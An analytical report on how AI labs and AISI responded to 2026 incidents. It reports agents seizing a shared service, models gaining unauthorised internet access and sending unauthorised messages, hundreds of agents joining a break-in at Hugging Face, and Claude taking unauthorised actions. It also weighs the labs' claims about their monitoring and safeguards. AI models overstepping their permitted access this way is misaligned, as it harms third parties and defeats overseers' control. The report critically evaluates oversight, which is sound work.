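On a favourable reading, oversight adapted as it should. Anthropic discarded flawed training in February and froze its training tasks in April, months before it knew of any outside harm. OpenAI paused its long-running model after a public post that did little damage, and it tightened the monitoring of Astra because of what the model might be able to do, before the model had done it. OpenAI's standards also seem to have risen over the summer. After agents took control of a shared service in early July, it resumed its cyber tests within two days, but after a model gained limited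 internet access in September, it stopped training its best models for 11 days.

The critical interpretation is that the laboratories changed course only after somebody was harmed or embarrassed. OpenAI had evidence of unauthorised messages and internet access in May and June, but removed the research model only after Hugging Face announced a break-in. Anthropic searched its own tests because of OpenAI's disclosure. AISI was still running agents with open internet access and no live monitoring four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack, although four days is not long to redesign a test.

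The critics are mostly right about tests, while the favourable interpretation fits training and internal use better. The laboratories revised their oversight early where they already expected trouble. They paid less attention to tests, perhaps because they trusted the sandbox or, in AISI's case, had been running tests this way for years. OpenAI's warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, but that is a weak defence of the decision on 27 June, because staff already knew by then that agents were using the system in ways nobody had intended.

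Most of the evidence for both interpretations comes from the organisations themselves:

| Claim | Who makes it | Outside support |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face | METR, using OpenAI's records | Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI did |
| OpenAI's staff saw warnings in May and June | OpenAI | Little, but the admission is against its interest |
| Monitoring of action sequences catches considerably more | OpenAI | None |
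| Current monitoring would have raised the alarm a day before the break-in | OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic found problems in over 10% of its training tasks | Anthropic | None |
| AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert | AISI | None yet, though AISI plans a review by METR |
| OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in its product safeguards | OpenAI | METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes |

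Press coverage adds less independent evidence than it appears to. For example, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) bases its account of the pauses on Anthropic's own post. The organisations' admissions of failure are probably reliable, since they had little reason to invent them, but they may have left out worse failures. Their claims that new safeguards work deserve more doubt. A laboratory could support such claims by publishing how many runs its monitors stopped, how many of those stops were false alarms, and how many incidents outsiders noticed first.
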